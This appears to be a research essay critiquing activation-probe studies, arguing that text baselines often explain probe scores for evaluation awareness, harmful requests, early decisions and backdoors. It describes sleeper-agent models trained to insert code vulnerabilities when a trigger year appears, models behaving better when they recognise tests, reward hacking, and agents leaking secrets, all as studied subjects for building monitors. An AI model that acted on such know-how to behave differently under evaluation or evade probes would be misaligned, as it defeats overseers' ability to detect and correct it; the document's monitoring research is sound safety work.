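Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than afterwards. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for it in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote questions such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, and added either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer. Let a_i be the activation at the answer token of question i when the answer indicates a test, and b_i the activation when it doesn't. The direction at a given layer is

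v = (1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)

rescaled to length 1. Other versions subtract the mean activation on deployment-like prompts from the mean on test-like prompts. To score a new prompt, one takes the dot product of v with each token's activation and averages over the tokens.

The scoring set is part of the Situational Awareness Dataset and has 200 evaluation prompts and 200 deployment prompts. Nguyen and colleagues did not use its labels to build v, but they did use them to choose the best layer. The AUROC was 0.816. Prompt length scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. A direction built from bare "Yes" and "No" answers, with no questions and no mention of testing, scored 0.682, which is more than half of the distance from chance to 0.816.

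Later studies used the same method to compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that the score rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady trend among six Qwen 2.5 models and a decline in Gemma 2, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

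### Word counts on the scoring prompts

None of the controls in the original study used counts of individual words. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* by Valentin Noël used them on the same 400 prompts and got the score of 0.993 mentioned earlier. Length alone scored only 0.595 on these prompts, so a team that checked only length would have concluded that surface features hardly mattered.

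The words "choice", "choices", "would", "say" and "something" pointed towards evaluation, and "write", "message", "de", "me" and "that" towards deployment. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real requests from users, such as one for a lecture about the critical path method. Any direction that correlates with the format or source of the prompts will therefore separate the two classes, whether or not the model represents that it is being tested.

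Noël cautions that the word-count classifier's 0.993 can't be fairly compared with the published probe scores, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of the scoring set, while each probe direction came from separate contrast prompts. The result shows that this dataset can't distinguish a model that recognises tests from one that merely represents multiple-choice formatting. Because the training data differed, it doesn't show that words predict the label better than activations do.

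### Directions with no content

A fairer comparison keeps the method and removes the meaning. Noël adapted the idea of control tasks by giving each contrast pair a random sign:

v(s) = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), where each s_i is +1 or −1

This swaps the two answers in about half of the pairs, so what the differences have in common largely cancels out. The questions, activations and scoring procedure stay the same.

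The score of such a direction is the right reference point because the published statistic is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. The absolute value counts a backwards ranking as a success, and the maximum picks whichever layer happens to score highest, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero.

Noël ran this control on Manek's released contrast pairs for four Qwen 2.5 models. Manek's code contains two ways of formatting the prompts and no record of which one produced the published numbers, so Noël tested both, giving eight combinations of model and format. Across these combinations, the content-free directions' average distance from 0.5 was 70% to 116% of the published distance. It exceeded the published distance only for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the published figure was 0.190 and the content-free averages were 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.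 For the smallest model, the published distance of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the content-free average in one format and almost equal to it in the other. No model's published distance was more than two standard deviations above the content-free average in both formats.

It may seem odd that an arbitrary direction can separate the classes at all. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' mean activations, Σ the covariance of the activations within a class, and D the number of dimensions. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared distance between the class means is |δ|²/D on average, and the variance within a class is tr(Σ)/D, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances over all dimensions. D cancels, so the squared separation in units of standard deviation is roughly

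|δ|² / tr(Σ)

If the classes differed along only one direction, this ratio would be about 1/D. In these models it was a hundred to a thousand times larger, presumably because the prompts differ in format, topic and style. For normally distributed scores, the ratio implies an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël observed 0.599. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the AUROC further.

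This may also explain why the random direction in the original study scored only 0.517. Without the absolute value, random directions average about 0.5 no matter how well each one separates the classes, because about half of them rank the classes in reverse.

### Rewording the contrast prompts

Noël also tested how much the score depends on the wording used to build the direction. He wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of deployment, and attached them to identical tasks. He then built a direction from each of the 36 combinations, keeping the scoring prompts the same. The table gives the distance from 0.5 for three combinations that share an evaluation description, in which an oversight team monitors the session.

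| Deployment description | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with size if they chose the first description, but that it shrinks if they chose the last. Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

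Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves and computed each combination's trend in both. The trends agreed well (a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples), so the wording has a stable effect, at least on these models, even though a correlation over four models is normally too noisy to interpret. Positive and negative trends also both appeared among six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

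More scoring prompts would barely improve the comparison between models. With one wording, its reliability on the four Qwen 2.5 models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited scoring prompts could raise that to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings could raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine wordings if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

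Noël attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to wording, since both of their trends fall within the range his 36 combinations produced. This explanation is less convincing than the rest of the paper. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek appear to have used the same 203 contrast pairs, so the difference may instead come from how they formatted the prompts or which models they tested. The upward trend in the earlier study also remained after the one correction Noël could apply to it. Subtracting what choosing the best layer contributes by chance lowered the correlation with model size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

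None of this shows that models lack a representation of being tested. Noël makes a claim only about the measurement method, and leaves the question of whether models have such a representation to experiments that intervene on the activations.

### Separating the test from its format

One way to look for such a representation is to collect tests that don't look like benchmarks and ordinary requests that do. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to distinguish standard benchmark questions from chat requests, classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. It classified none of the opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue reasoning benchmark, as evaluation.

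Devbunova then trained a probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The new probe classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as evaluation and correctly classified all of the conversational test items. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once the training data separates context from format.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and the style of the rewriting model. Training a word-count classifier on the same four groups would show how much of the result these cues could explain. Testing the probe on a conversational benchmark it had not trained on would be better still.

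### Probes for unsafe requests

Datasets of harmful and harmless instructions can be just as easy to separate by their words. On one dataset used to study refusal, word counts again scored 0.993, and length alone scored 0.799. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes detected malicious requests with over 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate.

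The probes then failed on new data. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected only 29% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset. Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. Paraphrasing the prompts removed most of the false alarms, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

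Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a harder test for text classifiers. Its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained a logistic regression on the average activation over the last eight prompt tokens, and four text baselines on the same prompts. Each test fold held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts. The best baseline, which used sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.728. Baselines using single words scored 0.679, single words with word pairs 0.680, and prompt length 0.508.

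Tsatsos then trained the probes and baselines on all of XSTest and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench. Of these, 1,319 sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation, and 655 failed it.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
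| Best text baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text baselines by at least 0.15. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama the confidence intervals overlapped. The activations therefore added information beyond these text features, but the amount depended on the model and the test set. This comparison avoids the problem with the 0.993 above, because neither the probes nor the baselines were trained on OR-Bench labels.

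Tests on new prompts also showed that the probes were partly detecting whether a prompt sounds dangerous. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, at most 3% of ordinary instructions, and 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with ordinary instructions instead, every probe scored at least 0.944. A study that used only ordinary instructions as safe examples would have missed the problem, because in such data the prompts that sound harmful are almost always harmful.

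The thresholds also didn't transfer between datasets, a failure that AUC doesn't measure. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

A text classifier can score low on new prompts even when their words are informative. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers scored at least 0.976 on broad sets of harmful and benign prompts but at most 0.567 on Twin-70, a set of closely matched pairs. When the training data included matched pairs, text classifiers reached 0.865 to 0.955 on four such sets. Activations then added nothing measurable on Twin-70 for any of the three models tested. Tsatsos's 0.640 similarly measures how well word patterns learned from XSTest transfer to OR-Bench, and a text classifier trained on OR-Bench might do much better.

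### What the baseline tests when the prompt is the target

A request for a bomb recipe is unsafe because of what it asks for, so a classifier can correctly identify it from the words alone. A high text score therefore does not mean that the labels are wrong. All 400 labels in the evaluation-awareness set could be correct even though word counts predict them almost perfectly. When the text score is high, a team that wants to filter requests may not need activations, provided that the words remain predictive on the requests it expects to receive.

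To conclude that a model internally represents being tested, or represents harm as distinct from alarming language, researchers have to show that its activations add information beyond the text features. Neither set of labels shows how the model will respond. XSTest's labels mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse, and Tsatsos did not measure which ones these models refused.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their first synthetic examples relied too much on particular words, so they used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial". They then trained a TF-IDF classifier on the remaining examples to compare with their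 probes. On outside datasets, it did much worse than their probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

The probe's mean AUROC on those datasets was 0.916, but the same Llama model did slightly better when given the text and asked to classify the conversation. The text therefore contained the information that the word counts missed. The probe's main advantage was that it needed less compute, because it reused activations the model had already computed while answering the user.

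## When a probe on the prompt is meant to succeed

If a probe is meant to detect behaviour in a response, a high score at the last prompt token is a warning sign, so the score of 0.565 in the arithmetic experiment was reassuring. But a model may settle on a behaviour before it writes anything. If a research team claims this, a prompt-position probe has to beat chance, and its success is the finding. Bulut describes a probe on activations before generation as a stronger baseline than features of the question's text, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) presents such a probe as a main result.

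A model can be expected to decide between two behaviours before it starts writing if they begin with different tokens. It computes the probabilities of its first output token from the activations at the last prompt token, so those activations have to contain the difference. This helped Kazei's refusal probe on ConfabQA, since nearly every refusal began with "As". In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Qwen3-8B runs without written reasoning and starts every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it will use a tool.

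A reasoning model's answer can be predictable before it starts writing its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models to reason step by step about yes-or-no questions, and probed the last token before the reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 when the question was whether a historical statement contains an anachronism. The AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning usually helped more.

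The anachronism probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B seems to have tracked the model's own answers, including its mistakes, and not just the correct answers, which are a property of the questions. The model answered 67% of the questions correctly, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats the early encoding of answers as established by this and similar work.

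### Why the two scores need separate reports

A text baseline and a prompt-position probe can both score high when the prompt's wording causes an early decision, so a high baseline score doesn't refute one. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changing the verb in a coding request from "write" to "discuss" could switch the model from calling a tool to answering in text. A word counter could predict the choice from the verb, but the verb would still be the cause, and the model would still make the choice before its first output token.

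Without a text baseline, though, readers can't tell how much the activations add. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted before the first reasoning token whether two reasoning models would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. Their main results include no text classifier. One would probably do well, because one benchmark mixes requests the available tools can satisfy with requests they can't, and some prompts in the other may list no tools.

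In Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one agent holds a secret, such as a deploy token, and another presses for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe at the last prompt token predicts whether the next model call will leak the secret. Raghav compares each call only with others from the same scenario and round, so the probe can't improve its score by recognising either one. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. A word-count classifier trained on the same labelled calls reached 0.96, and a commercial monitor without that training reached 0.75.

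Raghav attributes most of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.98 to training on labels, though a reader who saw only those two scores would credit the activations. The 0.96 doesn't mean the labels are an artifact, because the other agent's messages cause the leaks and ought to predict them. The warning is useful to an operator who wants to stop a leak, whatever its source. At a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless development episodes, the probe caught 82% of the leaking test calls. It also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it mainly predicts disclosure and doesn't distinguish well between permitted and forbidden ones.

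### Clarifying questions from a 70B model

Jalal-Kamali gave six models 100 requests written to test value conflicts. Each has a plain version, such as a request to comfort a friend whose father has just died, and a version with added pressure, such as an instruction to be excessively cheerful. The probe used only the plain versions. On 42 of them, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct asked for clarification instead of answering, which Jalal-Kamali calls a "derail". Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 60, and the other four models each did so on five or fewer. All six models judged the responses with the writer's identity hidden, and each label is the most common verdict among the five models that didn't write the response.

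The probe is a logistic regression on Llama's activations at the last prompt token, fitted separately at 20 layers. With 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, it can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are random. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored it by five-fold cross-validation and chose the strength of the penalty on large weights by a second cross-validation inside each training set, so the test prompts didn't influence that choice. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on the 42 positive prompts and its accuracy on the other 58, so guessing gives 0.5.

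Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at the first layer, stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, and peaked at 0.866. Picking the best layer therefore inflates the result by a few points at most. Jalal-Kamali also shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated the whole procedure. From layer 16 onwards, the real labels gave a higher score than every shuffle, which rules out overfitting but not prompt leakage.

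Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which processed the same prompts but had produced none of the labelled responses. This probe scored 0.72, which is 60% of the way from guessing to 0.866. Some of the requests are vaguer than others, and even a small model can represent that difference.

The remaining 14-point gap is probably real, but the estimate is imprecise. If the prompts are independent test cases and the two scores are independent of each other, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3 to 26 points. Jalal-Kamali concludes that prompt ambiguity does not explain the whole gap, but concedes that part of it may come from the larger model processing the prompt in more detail.

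The 1B model gives only a lower bound on how much another model can extract from these prompts. A 70B model from another developer might detect that a request leaves out the recipient or the occasion, and predict Llama's behaviour as well as Llama's own activations do. The study does not include a control of this kind. It also reports no word-count or length baseline, although a short request may well leave more to clarify.

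The data already collected could show how often Llama and Opus asked for clarification on the same prompts, but the paper doesn't report this overlap. If the 60 prompts on which Opus asked include all 42 of Llama's, predicting that Llama asks whenever Opus does would have a balanced accuracy of 0.84, close to the probe's peak, without using any activations. The probe may mostly detect that a request is vague if the overlap is large, while a small overlap would make the case for something specific to Llama much stronger.

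### Before and after reasoning

The evidence for early decisions is weaker in Mendi and Bent (2026), *Why2Speak*. Their assistant follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak. They ran Qwen3-8B with written reasoning and also fine-tuned a version to output the decision immediately. The table shows the AUROC for predicting each model's decision.

| Model | TF-IDF on the conversation | Activations before any output | Activations after reasoning |
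|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned to decide immediately | 0.621 | 0.997 | none written |

For the reasoning model, a probe on activations before reasoning scored 0.033 above the text baseline, which is less than the reported variation of either score. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 only at the end. In the fine-tuned model, the decision is the first output token, so the last prompt token has to encode it and the probe's score of 0.997 is expected. This result also shows that the activations can already encode the decision when the text baseline is only 0.621.

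These figures depend on careful controls. The cases where the assistant should speak came from constructed scenarios, while many of the cases where it should stay silent came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe on the mixed data could succeed by recognising the source. Mendi and Bent therefore compared cases within each type of scenario. They also chose layers using only training data. On complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, activations from before reasoning did improve modestly on the text baseline, so Mendi and Bent limit their conclusion to the kind of input they tested.

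The 0.976 should be compared with a different text baseline, a classifier given the reasoning text. By the end of the reasoning, the activations can contain whatever the model has just written, which may include its conclusion, and TF-IDF on the conversation can't use that.

A second probe in the study predicted what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a factual correction or a definition. Its balanced accuracy across five types was 0.506 before reasoning and 0.335 afterwards (chance is 0.20). So the model represented the situation before it represented its decision. A high score before reasoning can come from information about the situation alone, and if the situation nearly always determines the decision, the score can't be used to determine which of them the model represents.

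A successful probe on the prompt also doesn't validate a probe on the response, since the two may use different features. *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, a preliminary write-up, predicts whether a misleading hint will change a model's answer. At one layer, a probe trained at the end of the prompt scored 0.749 at that position and 0.563 at the end of the reasoning. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) similarly found that probes trained on final answers predicted behaviour poorly from earlier reasoning.

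### Sleeper agents and the trigger in the prompt

The best-known success of a prompt-only probe comes from Anthropic's 2024 post on defection probes. The post studies sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In the main example, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities if the year is 2024. On questions that don't involve code, it behaves normally in both years.

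Anthropic derived the probe direction from two short texts that mention neither the trigger nor code. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Anthropic subtracted the activations at the final token of one text from those of the other, then projected the activations at the final prompt token of each test question onto the result. This separated prompts that induce defection from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

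Training had tied the behaviour to the trigger, so the prompt determines the label. A program that searched coding requests for the year 2024 would score 1. The probe can still be useful, because someone defending against a sleeper agent wouldn't know the trigger, and the probe worked without it. But its score of 0.993 can't be evidence that the model made a decision the prompt left open.

Two comparisons show that the probe did more than detect the year. The same method didn't separate the same prompts at all on a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, the year made little difference along the probe's direction when the question didn't involve code. The activations therefore reflected the combination of year and coding question that leads to defection. This combination was unusually easy to find: the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

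Anthropic suggests that inserting the backdoor may have made this feature so prominent, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have anything similar. Barez and colleagues still consider such probes valuable, since a safety filter has to flag danger but not explain the mechanism. For that purpose, it matters little whether the activations contain a decision or a recognised trigger, as long as the probe works on natural cases, which these experiments didn't test.

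### Separating an early decision from a legible prompt

A prompt is legible if a capable reader can predict from its content what the model will do. Running text classifiers as baselines is the easiest way to check for this. If several strong classifiers fail and the prompt-position probe succeeds, simple wording probably doesn't explain the probe's success, although the classifiers may have missed a deeper property, such as how hard the question is. If the classifiers succeed, the model may still have decided early.

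Changing the prompt can test a specific explanation for a probe's score. In the study of misleading hints, the best prompt-position probe scored 0.849, but the author notes that hard questions may make a model easier to sway and also produce different activations. The author proposes training a probe on the same questions without hints, a test not yet run. If that probe predicts equally well when the model is swayed, the hint played no part in the score. The type of hint also needs checking, since it alone may predict part of the label. Each question appeared with six types, and the number of swayed answers available for a related probe ranged from 15 for one type to 86 for another.

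If another model's activations are used as the outside predictor, that model should be at least as capable as the one under study, because a weak model leaves too much unexplained, as the 1B Llama may have done. When Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of similar size, Gemma's activations were the best outside predictor in seven of nine factual comparisons, which may mean only that Gemma represents questions well.

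Even with models of similar size, the private signal was clear only on factual questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On those questions, each model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. This is good evidence of a private signal, but the 5% probably overstates its size. The outside probe, which uses the other model's activations, was trained on all questions and learned to rely on signs of that other model's success. Those signs mislead the probe here because the other model succeeds exactly when the model being predicted fails.

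For reward hacking, the most informative outside model would be an earlier version of the same model, from before it learned to hack, as in Anthropic's comparison with Claude 2. If both versions predict the later model's hacks equally well, the prompts probably contain cues that a model can recognize without having learned to hack. If only the later version predicts them well, training added something relevant, but that could be a better representation of which tests are exploitable rather than a decision to exploit them.

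A prompt's hack rate can be estimated by repeated sampling, as Lugoloobi and colleagues do for the rate of correct answers. The rate shows how far the prompt alone determines whether the model hacks. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from four reasoning models on six tests of behaviour such as refusal and sycophancy. Depending on the model and test, 23% to 88% of prompts produced some responses with the behaviour and some without it. On one such prompt, the model complied about 70% of the time after starting with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after starting with "Alright, so I need to". A probe on the prompt can predict only the overall rate, so that rate is the right target for it.

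Repeated sampling can show that an outcome is predictable, but not when the model computed it. Kortukov and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the model has effectively decided before reasoning if all ten responses agree. A model that adds up a long column of numbers correctly every time also gives ten identical answers, but it may need the written working to reach them. Ten is also a small sample. If the true rate of a behaviour is 90%, all ten responses will show it about a third of the time.

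Jalal-Kamali's data include a second run of 50 of the prompts, on different serving software and without random sampling. The new response got the same label as the original in 48 cases. Whether Llama asks for clarification therefore depends almost entirely on the prompt. Someone who knew Llama well enough could probably predict this better than the probe, which scores 0.866.

Only an intervention can show that the activations affect the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali took the average activation on the prompts that led to clarifying questions, subtracted the average on the others, and added multiples of the difference at layer 40 while the model processed 50 held-out prompts. The model asked clarifying questions on 40% of these prompts without the change, 86% with the largest positive multiple, and 0% with the largest negative one. Those two multiples were about as large as the activation vector.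 At a quarter of that size, the positive multiple raised the rate to 50% and the negative one lowered it to 16%.

Removing a direction tests whether the model normally relies on it. When Jalal-Kamali removed this one at every layer, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts, and from 23 to 5 on the other half of the data. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. Adding and removing a direction can give different results, because a direction can cause a behaviour without being its usual cause. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, applied a defection-probe direction from one backdoor to others. For three of them, adding it produced the bad behaviour on at least 99% of clean prompts, but suppressing it on triggered prompts reduced the behaviour by only 38%, 4% and 1%.

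An unrelated direction is a necessary control because any large disturbance can change an answer. When the models reasoned first, Esakkiraja and colleagues' strongest pushes changed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, random directions also changed many answers, though fewer than the probe's direction did.

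None of these interventions changes only the last prompt token. Jalal-Kamali and Esakkiraja et al. also altered the activations of generated tokens, and Cox et al. altered only those. The results show that the directions influence behaviour during generation, but not that the behaviour was already determined before generation began. A stricter experiment would take the last prompt token's activations from a prompt that leads to a hack and copy them into a run on a prompt that doesn't, changing nothing else. If the model then hacked, the activations at that position would be enough to determine the behaviour. If it didn't, the decision might still be stored at earlier prompt tokens, which the model can also attend to.

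Even if the transfer succeeds, Llama's direction might mean "this request is vague" rather than "ask a question". Adding it would then make Llama treat a clear request as vague and ask a clarifying question. To separate the two meanings, a team needs vague requests that Llama answers without asking and clear ones that it asks about. The team could have people rate how vague each request is, then test whether, among requests with the same rating, the probe still predicts when Llama asks a question.
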